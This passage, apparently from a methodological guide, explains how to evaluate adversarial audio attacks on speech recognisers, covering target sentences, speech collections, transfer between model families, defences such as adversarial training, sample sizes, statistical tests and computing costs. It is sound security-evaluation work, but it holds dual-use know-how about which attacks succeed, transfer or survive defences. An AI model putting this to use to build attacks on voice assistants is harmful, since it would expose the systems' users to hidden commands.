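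Duration also matters for per-recording attacks. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) tested how many phones, the individual sounds of speech, they could hide in each second of a recording. They attacked Kaldi, a widely used toolkit that recognises phones before assembling them into words. For each rate, they made 200 examples with different targets and recordings, using 500 iterations per example. The word error rate against the target was lowest at about four phones per second, barely changed at slower rates and rose clearly at faster ones.

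"Open the door" has nine phones, so at four phones per second it needs a recording a little over two seconds long. In a later experiment, Schönherr and colleagues paired recordings and targets at random but replaced the recording whenever the rate exceeded six phones per second. At their most permissive loudness setting, 98 of 100 attacks on speech produced exactly the target within 5,000 iterations, but that success rate applies only to targets that need no more than six phones per second.

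Qin and colleagues matched each target to the length of the original sentence, using targets from the same LibriSpeech test set. This is less cautious than it sounds, because ordinary speech has roughly ten or more phones per second, which allows much denser targets. Their attack still always succeeded on Lingvo, which does not need to pass through a fixed sequence of phones, so the best phone rate for Kaldi may not apply to other recognisers.

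The number of different targets also matters. Olivier and Raj used three sentences and gave each recording the one closest in length to its true transcript. This makes recognisers easy to compare, but a success rate based on three sentences is weak evidence of an attacker's chance of producing any sentence they choose. Targets from audiobooks are similarly limited for judging the risk to voice assistants, since a recogniser may assign a literary sentence a higher or lower probability than "open the door".

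### Choosing the speech

The difficulty of reaching a target sentence can depend on the recording the attacker alters. Schönherr and colleagues hid a sentence in speech and in music, tightly limiting how far the perturbation could rise above the estimated hearing threshold. After 500 iterations, the word error rate against the target was 93% for speech and 60% for music. Speech is harder to use because the attacker has to suppress the original words as well as add new ones.

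The choice of speech collection can affect the result even more. Xie and colleagues trained a generator on LibriSpeech to attack a wav2vec 2.0 model. At their strongest setting, it raised the word error rate by 33 percentage points on LibriSpeech and by 183 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers with many accents and microphones. A second generator, trained on Common Voice, raised it by 18 and 175 points respectively. The speech used for testing therefore affected the result much more than the speech used to train the generator.

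Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to how accurate the recogniser was on each collection before the attack. It was trained on LibriSpeech and got about 2% of words wrong there, compared with 26% on Common Voice. But Common Voice clips are also short, about five seconds on average, so the three seconds that the attack altered covered more than half of a typical clip. Testing the attack on LibriSpeech recordings of the same length would help separate these two explanations.

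Recording quality may also explain why results for the Kenansville attack disagree. The attack removes the weakest frequencies from a recording without using the recogniser. Olivier and Raj found that it barely increased errors on LibriSpeech unless the distortion was easy to hear. Its inventors had reported better results, but the examples they released came from lower-quality recordings. Olivier and Raj suggest that the attack works best on speech that is already difficult to recognise.

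Changing the speech collection can reverse the ranking of two attacks on the same recogniser. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) compared their method, T-SemAttack, with an earlier attack, AudioShield, on nine recognisers. T-SemAttack caused more errors on all nine when the recordings came from a single English reader, but AudioShield caused more on two of them when the recordings came from many English speakers. On one of those two, Qwen3-ASR, the word error rate was 51% for AudioShield and 37% for T-SemAttack. AudioShield's perturbations had more energy than the speech in both collections, so loudness does not explain the change.

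An attack's results also depend on the language of the speech. When Zhang and colleagues switched from the English recordings of many speakers to Chinese ones, T-SemAttack's error rate fell from 72% to 19% on a recogniser from the Chinese company iFlytek but rose from 104% to 145% on VibeVoice.

### Related and unrelated recognisers

Recognisers that share pretrained weights are not independent tests of an attack, so testing only on them can overstate how well it transfers. Olivier and Raj built perturbations that changed the internal features of a pretrained wav2vec 2.0 network as much as possible, then tried them on all seven recognisers. At 20 decibels, the word error rates were 82% and 96% on the two models fine-tuned from that network and between 8% and 23% on the other five.

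Xie and colleagues found a similar divide between families of models. Their generator for wav2vec 2.0 raised the word error rate of HuBERT, a CTC model with similar pretraining, from about 2% on clean speech to as much as 19%. It raised the rate of the small version of Whisper from about 4% to between 4.1% and 4.9%. They also tried a generator built on HuBERT, a version that received the correct upcoming words instead of a prediction, and a universal perturbation. None of these raised Whisper's word error rate by more than about 1.5 percentage points.

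Xie and colleagues attribute this to Whisper's design, in which the decoder uses the surrounding words and the encoder processes the clean speech on both sides of the altered three seconds. The variety of attacks supports their view that no single part of their method caused the failure, but they made every perturbation using wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT. Their experiment shows that these perturbations do not transfer to Whisper. An attack built on Whisper itself can still work well, as the muting attack does.

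Attacks built on Whisper can also transfer to HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* describes an attack, built on the small version of Whisper, that produced word error rates of about 40% on HuBERT and 42% on wav2vec 2.0. The attack converts each recording into features, alters them and regenerates the whole recording with a vocoder, a network that turns features back into sound. It has no limit on the signal-to-noise ratio, so it has much more freedom than an attack that adds three seconds of sound at 20 decibels.

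An average can hide the difference between recognisers the attacker used and ones the attacker had never seen. Zhang and colleagues report an average word error rate of 61% across the nine recognisers on their single-reader recordings. They used two of the nine, HuBERT and Whisper, to build the perturbations, and those two had error rates of 157% and 111%. The other seven averaged 41%, ranging from 20% to 64%.

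### Testing against defences

Defences can completely change how attacks rank. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* compared six attacks on the small version of Whisper, with and without several defences. Four of the defences used adversarial training, in which a recogniser learns from attacked recordings paired with the correct transcripts. Another, PVP Vote, relies on varying numerical precision. The table gives word error rates on LibriSpeech for four of the attacks. VMI-FGSM is a gradient-based method designed to transfer between models.

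| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training (four versions) | PVP Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7–5.9% | 4.8% |
| Projected gradient descent | 61.1% | 8.1–9.8% | 45.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.8% | 30.3–39.1% | 78.3% |
| Muting Whisper | 99.5% | 5.9–6.1% | 79.5% |
| Feature-vocoder attack | 75.4% | 67.2–71.3% | 78.6% |

Muting Whisper was the strongest of the six attacks on the undefended model and against the PVP Vote defence. It was the weakest under every version of adversarial training, where the model's word error rate was almost the same as for clean speech. The feature-vocoder attack lost little of its effect under any of these defences. Its inventors argue that adversarial training prepares a recogniser for added noise, whereas their method produces a new recording without a separate layer of noise.

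A vocoder might cause errors simply by reconstructing the speech badly. To test this, the researchers removed the part of the objective that made the recogniser fail, and the recogniser's word error rate dropped to 6.6%. People transcribed the attacked recordings with a word error rate of 5.5%, so the words were still clear to human listeners.

The researchers built every attack on the undefended model and then played the results to the defended ones. The low figures are therefore evidence that an old clip stops working when the recogniser changes. That is useful to an operator, but it is much weaker than showing that adversarial training stops muting attacks by someone who knows about the defence. Such an attacker could build a new muting clip on an adversarially trained copy of Whisper, and the experiment did not test how well that would work.

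Defences can also cause errors. When Zhang and colleagues tried to disrupt attacks on VibeVoice by changing the speed of the recordings, T-SemAttack still had a word error rate of 90%. But recordings with only random noise had a rate of 58% after the same speed change, so the defence probably caused many of the errors. The most effective defence they tried, AudioPure, uses a generative model to clean the sound. It reduced T-SemAttack's word error rate to 22%, compared with 9% for recordings with random noise.

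### Putting the test together

A sensible panel for testing a general claim about speech recognition includes at least one CTC model, one encoder-decoder model, one transducer and one audio language model, with as little shared pretraining as possible. Several sizes of Whisper can show whether size matters, but they should count as one family. An older model such as DeepSpeech is useful mainly for checking that a reimplemented attack matches its published results. An operator can test only the recogniser in service, its likely replacement and any public model from which it was fine-tuned, since an attacker could use that public model to build perturbations.

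The evaluator should compute white-box attacks separately for every recogniser on the panel. Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) released most of the altered recordings in *Speech Robust Bench* but left out the adversarial ones for this reason. If every recogniser receives the same attacked files, the test measures a white-box attack on the recogniser used to create them and a transfer attack on all the others. Both results are useful, but the evaluator should report them in separate columns.

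A good starting point is the speech Shah and colleagues used, which consists of English audiobooks from LibriSpeech, recorded English talks from TED-LIUM and Spanish audiobooks. They apply per-recording and universal attacks to all three, at signal-to-noise ratios from 10 to 40 decibels, and build the universal perturbations from separate recordings. LibriSpeech makes the results comparable with earlier work, while the talks have more varied vocabulary and pronunciation. All three collections are professional recordings, so an evaluator should add some ordinary ones, ideally from the people who will use the system. The evaluator should also report the word error rate for each collection both with and without the attack. Shah and colleagues found that robustness differed noticeably between English and Spanish and between male and female speakers, and a single average would hide these differences.

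Every attack in a comparison needs the same pairs of recordings and targets, chosen before any attack runs. A useful set of targets contains short commands, ordinary sentences and a few sentences with rare words, spread over several rates of phones per second. The evaluator can then report success separately for each length. If some targets are too long for their recordings, keeping them in a separate group rather than replacing them shows where the attack stops working.

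The evaluator can test each defence on four kinds of recording: clean speech, speech with random noise as loud as the attack, attacks built on the undefended recogniser, and attacks built with the defence in place. Clean and noisy speech show how much the defence worsens recognition for ordinary users. The first set of attacks shows whether existing perturbations still work, and the second shows whether an attacker who knows about the defence can get around it. If the second set does worse than the first, the search for new perturbations has probably failed, because the attacker could have reused the first set.

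## Deciding how many recordings to test

After choosing the recognisers, the speech and the target sentences, the evaluator decides how many recordings to attack. Attacking more recordings gives a more precise estimate of the success rate but takes more computing time. Many researchers use 100, which is enough to establish that an attack usually works but seldom enough to show which of two good attacks is better.

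### Test sizes in published work

The habit of testing 100 recordings goes back to Carlini and Wagner, who used the first 100 in the Common Voice test set. Taori and colleagues used the same ones. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2019) did too, and called them "the convention in the field". Their paper, *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack*, describes a way to speed up the attack by concentrating on the parts of a recording that still produce wrong letters. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) also followed the convention in *WaveGuard*, where they tested a method for detecting attacked recordings.

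Researchers have kept testing 100 recordings even with other datasets. *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) compared four attacks on synthesised recordings of the first 100 of the 720 Harvard sentences, a standard list for testing speech intelligibility.

| Work | Recordings tested | Selection | Time per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 100, with ten targets each | first in the Common Voice test set | about an hour |
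| Liu, Wan and colleagues | 100 | first in the Common Voice test set | 251 seconds |
| *WaveGuard* | 100 | first in the Common Voice test set | not given |
| Qin and colleagues | 1,000, or 100 for some tests | random, from LibriSpeech | not given |
| Olivier and Raj | all of LibriSpeech's clean test set, or 100 for the three costliest attacks | not given for the 100 | not given |
| *Beyond Waveform Robustness* | 999 | part of LibriSpeech's clean test set | about 10 seconds |
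| Wilbrand Peña and colleagues | 100 | first of the Harvard sentences | 16 to 362 seconds |

A small test made sense for Carlini and Wagner. At an hour each, their 1,000 attempts would have taken six weeks on one graphics card, although they shortened this by running ten at once. A small test is harder to justify for faster attacks. Liu, Wan and colleagues reported that their attack was about 14 times as fast as the original, yet they tested no more recordings with it. Testing 1,000 would have taken about three days. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues' fastest attack could have covered all 720 Harvard sentences in just over three hours. The 999 attacks in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* took 2.8 hours on one card.

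Using the same 100 recordings as everyone else makes results easier to compare, but the first 100 files in a list are not a random sample. They may include several from one speaker, and the list can change between releases of a dataset. A random sample with published file names is just as easy for others to reuse. Researchers who adjust an attack until it works well on the recordings they report results for will also overestimate its success on new ones. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* avoided this by using separate recordings to choose the settings for every attack.

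### How precise a success rate is

If each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. An exact 95% confidence interval, also called a Clopper-Pearson interval, leaves out a true success rate if it would give a result at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, less than 2.5% of the time. When all $n$ attempts succeed, the lower end $L$ is easy to calculate:

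$$L^n=0.025,\qquad\text{so}\qquad L=0.025^{1/n}.$$

| Successes | Success rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69.2% to 100% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% | 96.4% to 100% |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% | 99.6% to 100% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82.4% to 95.1% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88.0% to 91.8% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 39.8% to 60.2% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 50% | 46.9% to 53.1% |

An attack that succeeds on all 100 recordings in a test could still have a true failure rate of one in 30. For success rates in the middle of the range, the width of the confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings, so a test ten times as large is only about three times as precise.

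Some results from 100 recordings are still clear. When Olivier and Raj ran Carlini and Wagner's attack, the intervals for its success rate were 56% to 75% and 84% to 96% on the two LSTM recognisers and 96% to 100% on each Transformer, so the difference between the two kinds of network is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. The test cannot show whether one Transformer is slightly harder to attack than another, because the attack succeeded 100% of the time on all of them.

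Intervals also help in judging replications. In *WaveGuard*, a rerun of Qin and colleagues' attack for echoing rooms succeeded on 47 of 100 recordings. The paper describes this as similar to the original result. The interval is 37% to 57%, which includes the 50% that Qin and colleagues reported for the quieter version of that attack but not the 63% they reported for a louder one.

### Telling two attacks apart

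Comparing two attacks takes more recordings than measuring one, because both success rates are uncertain. The usual way to plan a comparison is to choose the smallest difference worth detecting and the power, which is the probability of detecting it. If the true success rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, their average is $\bar p$, and each attack runs on its own set of recordings, the number of recordings per attack is about

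$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to 80% power.

| True success rates | Recordings needed per attack |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 93 |
| 75% and 90% | 100 |
| 90% and 95% | 435 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,565 |
| 98% and 99% | 2,319 |

If two attacks have true success rates of 90% and 95%, a comparison using 100 recordings per attack would detect the difference about a quarter of the time.

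Comparing two attacks usually takes fewer recordings if both are run on the same ones. Some recordings are hard for every attack, and separate samples may by chance give one attack more of them. When the recordings are shared, the evaluator can compare the attacks using only those on which one succeeds and the other fails. In an invented example, attack A succeeds on 180 of 200 recordings (90%) and attack B on 190 (95%).

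| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | 178 | 2 |
| **A fails** | 12 | 8 |

The attacks disagree on 14 recordings, and B wins 12 of them. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour A as B, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur 1.3% of the time. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. If the same two totals had come from separate sets of 200 recordings, the standard test would have given a probability of about 6%, which most researchers would not accept as evidence of a difference.

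When both attacks are run on the same recordings and disagree on 7% of them, as here, a paired test needs about 218 recordings (436 attack runs) to reach 80% power. Testing the attacks on separate recordings would take 870 runs. The paired test needs fewer runs because the attacks tend to fail on the same recordings. If their failures were unrelated, they would disagree on 14% of recordings, and the paired test would need about 438 recordings (876 runs), about as many runs as testing on separate recordings.

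Readers can sometimes reconstruct this table from the published rates. On the same 100 sentences, Wilbrand Peña and colleagues report a success rate of 98% for their own attack, GATAS, which alters the synthesiser's internal representation of each speech sound, and rates of 99%, 100% and 100% for three others. Two of those attacks never failed, so GATAS's two failures are its only disagreements with either of them. Two disagreements would go the same way half the time by chance. It takes at least six, all in the same direction, to bring that probability below 5%.

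A much larger test could separate 98% from 99%, but that difference is too small to matter when choosing an attack. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues count any change in the transcript as a success. When every attack scores close to the maximum under that rule, a stricter rule or a measurement that can take many values is more informative than extra recordings. For example, GATAS scored 4.5 on an automatic five-point estimate of how natural the speech sounds, while two of its rivals scored 2.1, and a paired test on the same 100 sentences easily separates GATAS from both.

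A paired comparison requires the same recordings in every setting, but the set can change unintentionally. Xie and colleagues varied how much speech their generator received and the delay before it altered the sound. Longer settings ruled out short recordings, so the test set shrank from 1,850 recordings to 859. A success rate measured on 859 recordings is still fairly precise, but these recordings are longer on average, and long sentences can be harder for this attack. Part of any fall in success at the longer settings could therefore come from the change in recordings. Scoring every setting on the 859 recordings they all share would remove this problem.

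### Which attempts are independent

All these calculations assume that the attempts are independent. Carlini and Wagner made 1,000 attempts by trying ten targets on each of 100 recordings. If those attempts were independent, their 100% success rate would imply a true rate of at least 99.6%. If success with one target guarantees success with all ten on the same recording, the lower bound is 96.4%. The right bound is probably between the two. Reusing recordings also limited what they could learn about the speech itself. They noticed that longer targets required more distortion and longer original sentences required less, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out, but they could not confirm this statistically.

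Qin and colleagues tested attacks on 100 recordings in 100 simulated rooms and reported success rates of 62.96% and 64.64% under two loudness limits. A test of 100 attempts can only produce whole percentages, so they presumably scored many combinations of recording and room. If they scored all 10,000 combinations and the results were independent, each rate would have a margin of error of about one percentage point, and the difference between the rates would look real. But testing one recording in 100 rooms gives less information than testing 100 different recordings, so the margin is probably wider.

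Statisticians often approximate the effect of such repetition by converting the number of attempts into an effective number:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of attempts, $m$ is the number of attempts in each group, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two attempts in the same group. If results for the same recording in different rooms had a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 combinations would give an estimate only about as precise as one from 200 independent attempts, with a margin of error of nearly seven percentage points.

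Recordings can also be grouped by speaker. LibriSpeech's clean test set contains 2,620 recordings by 40 people, or about 65 each. Even a correlation of 0.05 between recordings by the same person would reduce the effective number of recordings to about 620. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* includes a loudspeaker and smartphone test that used 100 sentences from only three people, which provides very little evidence about anyone else's speech. Listening tests can have the same weakness. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues collected 100 ratings of each attack's sound quality, but these came from ten people listening to the same ten clips.

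Playing one file repeatedly gives the narrowest evidence. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) played each attack recording ten times, and the most successful one worked four times. The interval for that result, 12% to 74%, applies to further playbacks of the same file, not to the method's chance of success with another sentence.

Target sentences can also repeat. *WaveGuard* used four target phrases for its 100 recordings, so an unusually easy phrase could affect a quarter of the results. Liu, Wan and colleagues drew their targets at random from Common Voice, but two of the five examples they print have the same target. Qin and colleagues avoided repeats in their main test by using 1,000 recordings and 1,000 separate target transcripts. If an evaluator can run 1,000 attempts, this design is better than testing ten targets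 on each of 100 recordings, unless the purpose is to study how targets differ.

When recordings unavoidably come in groups, such as several from each speaker, the evaluator can calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole groups, a method called the cluster bootstrap. With 40 speakers, a computer draws 40 at random, allowing the same speaker to appear more than once, and calculates the success rate over all their recordings. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The method also works for word error rates, which the binomial formula does not cover. To compare two attacks, the computer calculates the difference between their results in every draw.

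### One universal perturbation is one result

Testing a universal perturbation on 10,000 recordings takes little time and gives a very precise success rate for that perturbation. The rate is much less informative about the method, because another perturbation built from a different random starting point, or with the recordings in a different order, may do better or worse.

In *SoundBreak*, Hussain and colleagues say that their success rates are sensitive to random initialisation, so they fixed the random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. This lets other researchers repeat the experiment, but it doesn't show what would have happened with other seeds. For their main comparison, they scored the perturbations on 2,000 questions from each of two of the three benchmarks. This gives a margin of error of at most about two percentage points for each perturbation, but the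 variation between seeds could be much larger.

This uncertainty makes some of their comparisons hard to interpret. They found that success did not rise steadily with the distortion limit. It was 49% at a limit of 0.3, 52% at 0.7 and 74% at 1.0. They attribute this to complex interactions between the limit and the optimisation. That is possible, but they give only one result for each limit. Repeating each condition with several seeds would show whether the pattern is reliable.

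Suppose an evaluator builds five perturbations with different seeds, tests each on 2,000 recordings and gets success rates of 62%, 71%, 75%, 80% and 87%. Treating all 10,000 attempts as independent gives an average of 75% with a margin of error below one point. An interval based on the spread of the five rates runs from about 63% to 87%. The second interval is the right one for predicting the method's average success rate, and testing more recordings would hardly narrow it.

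An attacker can build five perturbations and keep the best, so they may not care how the average one performs. An evaluator can measure this strategy, but has to choose the best perturbation on one set of recordings and score it on another. Otherwise, part of its measured lead over the other four will be luck. The cost should include building all five.

Per-recording attacks also make random choices, but each recording gets its own search, so the effects of chance largely average out over the test set. Running the whole test with two or three random seeds is a useful check when the search relies heavily on chance, as a genetic algorithm does.

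### Dividing a fixed amount of computing time

Most evaluators have a limited amount of computing time. If the total is $T$ and an attack takes $t$ per recording on average, the number of recordings $n$ must satisfy

$$n\,t\le T.$$

With 100 hours on a graphics card, an evaluator could attack 100 recordings for an hour each or 1,000 recordings for six minutes each. Suppose the attack's true success rate is 80% within six minutes and 95% within an hour.

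| Plan | Typical result | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 recordings, one hour each | 95 of 100 | 88.7% to 98.4% |
| 1,000 recordings, six minutes each | 800 of 1,000 | 77.4% to 82.4% |

The second interval is narrower, but it is for the success rate of six-minute attacks. An evaluator who used it to estimate the success rate of hour-long attacks would get a figure about 15 percentage points too low, and running more six-minute attacks would not correct the error.

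Testing more recordings with shorter attacks is better when extra time would barely raise the success rate. If the rate were 94% after six minutes and 95% after an hour, the short attacks would underestimate the final rate by only one point, and the typical sampling error would fall from about two points to less than one. In this example, the long attacks are worthwhile only if the extra 54 minutes raise the success rate by more than about two points. A pilot on 20 or 30 separate recordings can give a rough estimate of the improvement and the time each attack takes.

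Stopping each attack as soon as it succeeds can make a long attack much faster. In the example with rates of 80% and 95%, four-fifths of the recordings would need no more than six minutes, and the rest would need at most an hour. The average would be at most 17 minutes, so 100 hours would cover about 357 recordings, with an interval of roughly 92% to 97%. GATAS uses this kind of rule, and its searches took about 5,100 queries on average, with a limit of 10,000. This saves time only if the evaluator has fixed the distortion limit in advance. An attack that continues after its first success to make the perturbation quieter, like Carlini and Wagner's, still needs the extra time.

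Early stopping can bias the success rate when many attacks run in parallel. The easy recordings finish first, so if the evaluator runs out of time and scores only the completed attacks, the rate will be too high. The evaluator can avoid this by processing the recordings in random order and in small batches, then dropping any batch that did not finish. Adding batches until the difference between two attacks becomes significant causes another bias, because each new test is another chance of a false positive. The evaluator should instead choose the number of recordings using the pilot and the power calculation.

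When one attack is much slower than the others, the evaluator can run the fast attacks on the full test set and the slow one on a random subset. Olivier and Raj similarly limited their three most computationally intensive attacks to 100 recordings. Qin and colleagues attacked 1,000 recordings but randomly chose 100 for their listening study and another 100 for the tests in simulated rooms.

A fair comparison in such a design uses only the recordings on which both attacks were tested. Suppose a fast attack succeeds on 80% of 1,000 recordings, and a slow attack succeeds on 96 of a random subset of 100. If the fast attack succeeds on 84 of those same 100, the slow attack's estimated advantage is 12 percentage points, not 16, because the subset happened to be a little easier. The evaluator must also choose the subset before seeing any results. Testing the slow attack only on recordings where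 the fast one failed would show how many additional recordings it succeeds on, but not its overall success rate.

For universal perturbations, most of the computing time goes into building the sound rather than testing it. Hussain and colleagues needed 20 to 25 hours on a graphics card for each perturbation, so 100 hours is enough to build four or five. Testing that many, each built with a different seed, on the same 1,000 recordings would reveal far more about the method than testing one on 10,000.

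## Measuring what an attack costs

According to Wen and colleagues, an efficient attack should use little time and computing and extend quickly to new recordings or models. Researchers report the resources an attack uses in several units, and two attacks with the same number of iterations can differ a hundredfold in how many queries they need.

### Units of cost

| Unit | What it counts | What it hides |
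|---|---|---|
| Iteration | updates of the perturbation | the work in each update |
| Forward or backward pass | runs through the network in either direction | the size of the network and the length of the recording |
| Query | inputs sent to the attacked model | the attacker's own computing, and how much each answer reveals |
| Second | elapsed time | the hardware, and how many attacks ran at once |
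| GPU-hour | time on a graphics card | the type of card, and how much of its capacity the attack used |
| Fee | money paid to a service | the attacker's own computing, and changes in price |

In a white-box attack, an iteration usually consists of one forward pass, which produces the recogniser's output, and one backward pass, which produces the gradients. The backward pass typically takes about twice as long as the forward pass. A black-box attacker cannot run a backward pass and has to estimate the gradients by querying the recogniser. Taori and colleagues calculated that a full estimate for a five-second clip would take 80,000 queries, one for each audio sample. They therefore tested only 100 randomly chosen samples at a time, and counted each round as one of their 3,000 generations. The earlier stage of their attack scored a whole population of candidate recordings in every generation.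 Abdullah and colleagues put the total for such attacks at hundreds of thousands of queries per recording.

*Decoding Deception* (Aravindhan G, Govindarajulu and Shah, 2025) describes a black-box attack whose iterations take less computation but achieve much less. Each iteration queries the recogniser three times, once for the current transcript and once each after nudging a single input value up and down, and then updates only that value. Applied directly to a five-second waveform, the attack would need 80,000 iterations and 240,000 queries to adjust every sample once, whereas a white-box attack adjusts them all in one iteration.

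The same number of iterations can also take different amounts of computation when every attack is white-box. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, the iterative attacks all had 50 steps. Each step of projected gradient descent runs forward and backward through Whisper. Each step of the feature-vocoder attack also runs forward and backward through the vocoder. VMI-FGSM, in its standard form, calculates gradients at several nearby points before each update. Both attacks therefore did more computation than projected gradient descent in the same number of steps. Counting passes, as the image benchmark AttackBench does, would include the extra gradients in VMI-FGSM, but it would count a pass through a small network the same as a pass through a large one.

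Queries are the natural unit when the attacker uses someone else's recogniser, because the operator can count them, limit them and charge for them. They are a poor measure of the attacker's own computing, since a transfer attack may take hours to build on the attacker's machine and then need only one query.

Seconds are easier to understand, but they depend on the machine and how the researchers used it. Carlini and Wagner cut the time per example from an hour to a few minutes by running ten attacks at once on an Nvidia 1080 Ti, although they then had to fine-tune each one separately. The hour is the latency, or how long an attacker waits for one result, which matters to someone who wants to attack a particular recording soon. The few minutes reflect the throughput, or how many results the card produces in a day, which matters to someone who wants to attack thousands of recordings.

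The next table divides reported times by the number of iterations. *Imperio* (2019) describes an attack designed to survive being played through a loudspeaker.

| Work | Iterations | Reported time | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | up to 5,000 | about 1 hour | 0.7, if all 5,000 ran |
| *Imperio* | 2,000 | about 80 minutes for 10 seconds of audio | 2.4 |
| *Beyond Waveform Robustness* | 50 | about 10 seconds | 0.2 |

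One iteration of the slowest attack took twelve times as long as one iteration of the fastest. The attacks used different recognisers, recordings and machines, so this ratio doesn't show how much more efficient one algorithm is than the other. For *Imperio*, the speed of a single processor core limited how fast each file could be processed, so a machine with more cores could process more files at once but could not finish any of them sooner.

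The recording and the target can also affect the time. Carlini and Wagner used at most 5,000 iterations when they started from speech, but 20,000 when they started from classical music. At the same speed, 20,000 iterations would take about four hours.

GPU-hours are useful for adding up the work of several cards, but a card from 2017 does much less computing in an hour than a current one. Converting GPU-hours into rental prices helps a little, since faster cards usually cost more to rent. Commercial services also charge fees, which vary by provider.

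A report of an attack's cost should also include its success rate at the same settings. Aravindhan G and colleagues describe their white-box attack as cost-effective and say that their methods can produce examples with a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 decibels within a minute. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which calculates the gradient once and shifts every input value by the same amount. At about 35 decibels, it raised Whisper's word error rate only from 5.60% to 5.66%. The error rate reached 64.8% only at about 15 decibels, where the perturbation had 100 times as much energy. Carlini and Wagner also found that a single step could spoil a transcript but was not effective for producing a chosen sentence.

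### Published costs

Abdullah and colleagues' 2020 survey gives a time for only five of its 18 attacks, and a query count for only five. It marks the other entries as not provided in the papers, but at least three of the missing times are there. Carlini and Wagner reported an hour. Alzantot and colleagues reported a median of 37 seconds on an Nvidia Titan X for their attack on single command words. *CommanderSong* (2018), which describes an attack that hides spoken commands in songs, gives an average time for each of 12 commands, from 1.0 to 1.9 hours.

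One of the five times in the survey, the 18 hours listed for *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), is the time spent testing one combination of music and target phrase, not generating an example. The paper describes another attack designed to work through a loudspeaker. The researchers saved 500 intermediate versions of the perturbation and played each one ten times, with pauses in between, which makes 5,000 playbacks at about 13 seconds each. An attacker who already knew which version to use would not have to repeat them.

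The survey's figure of 1,000 queries for Carlini and Wagner is also doubtful, because their paper gives a limit of 5,000 iterations per attack. The figure may come from the number of attacks in their test, which was 1,000.

With these corrections, the table would have at least seven generation times instead of five, assuming the other four are right. Abdullah and colleagues' complaint that researchers seldom publish costs would still hold. But the errors show how easily a reader can miss a cost stated in one sentence of a paper, or mistake the cost of testing an attack for the cost of making it.

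*CommanderSong* gives unusually detailed times. It divides the length of each command, in frames, by the hours needed to hide it in a song, because longer commands take longer. The results still range from about 145 to 231 frames per hour. The researchers noticed that commands with words such as "GPS" and "airplane" took longer, as did some rock songs. They describe their machine only as a server with a 1,075-megahertz graphics card and 12 gigabytes of memory, so another team would have to guess which card to use to compare times.

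### Preparation cost and marginal cost

A universal perturbation or a generator takes a lot of computing to build and very little to use. A single average cannot describe it, because the average depends on how many recordings the attacker goes on to alter. The total cost of attacking $N$ recordings is

$$C(N)=F+N\,m,$$

where $F$ is the preparation cost and $m$ is the marginal cost of each recording.

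A per-recording attack has a large $m$ and a small $F$. If its preparation cost is close to zero, a generator becomes cheaper once the number of recordings exceeds

$$N^*=\frac{F}{m_{\text{per-recording}}-m_{\text{generator}}}.$$

Suppose a generator takes 20 GPU-hours, or 72,000 seconds, to train and then almost no time per recording. It takes less total time than an attack that needs 37 seconds per recording once there are more than about 1,950 recordings ($72{,}000/37$). A preparation time of 20 hours is realistic, since Hussain and colleagues needed 20 to 25 hours for each universal perturbation in *SoundBreak*.

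| Time of the per-recording attack | Similar to | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Carlini and Wagner, one at a time | 20 recordings |
| 6 minutes | Carlini and Wagner, ten at a time | 200 recordings |
| 37 seconds | Alzantot and colleagues | about 1,950 recordings |
| 10 seconds | *Beyond Waveform Robustness* | 7,200 recordings |

The break-even point varies by a factor of 360, so a claim that generators take less compute than per-recording attacks means little unless it states the number of recordings. The table illustrates the calculation but isn't a fair comparison, because these attacks ran on different GPUs and had different goals.

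The calculation also requires the mean time per recording, because multiplying a median by the number of recordings does not give the total time. Alzantot and colleagues report only a median. If a few slow searches raised the mean to 60 seconds, the break-even point would fall to 1,200 recordings.

Besides the final training run, preparation may include collecting speech, training a substitute for the recogniser, trying several settings and discarding runs that fail. Someone who builds five universal perturbations and keeps the best has used 100 GPU-hours instead of 20, which raises the break-even point against the 37-second attack to about 9,730 recordings. Per-recording attacks need tuning too, and a fair calculation subtracts that tuning time from the generator's preparation time before dividing to find the break-even point.

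Who trains the generator also matters. If researchers publish a trained generator, the next attacker can use it without training one, as long as the recogniser hasn't changed. If the operator replaces the recogniser and the old generator stops working, the attacker has to train a new one. A generator that needs 1,950 recordings to break even will never do so if each version of the recogniser lasts for only 1,000.

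### Attempts that run out of time

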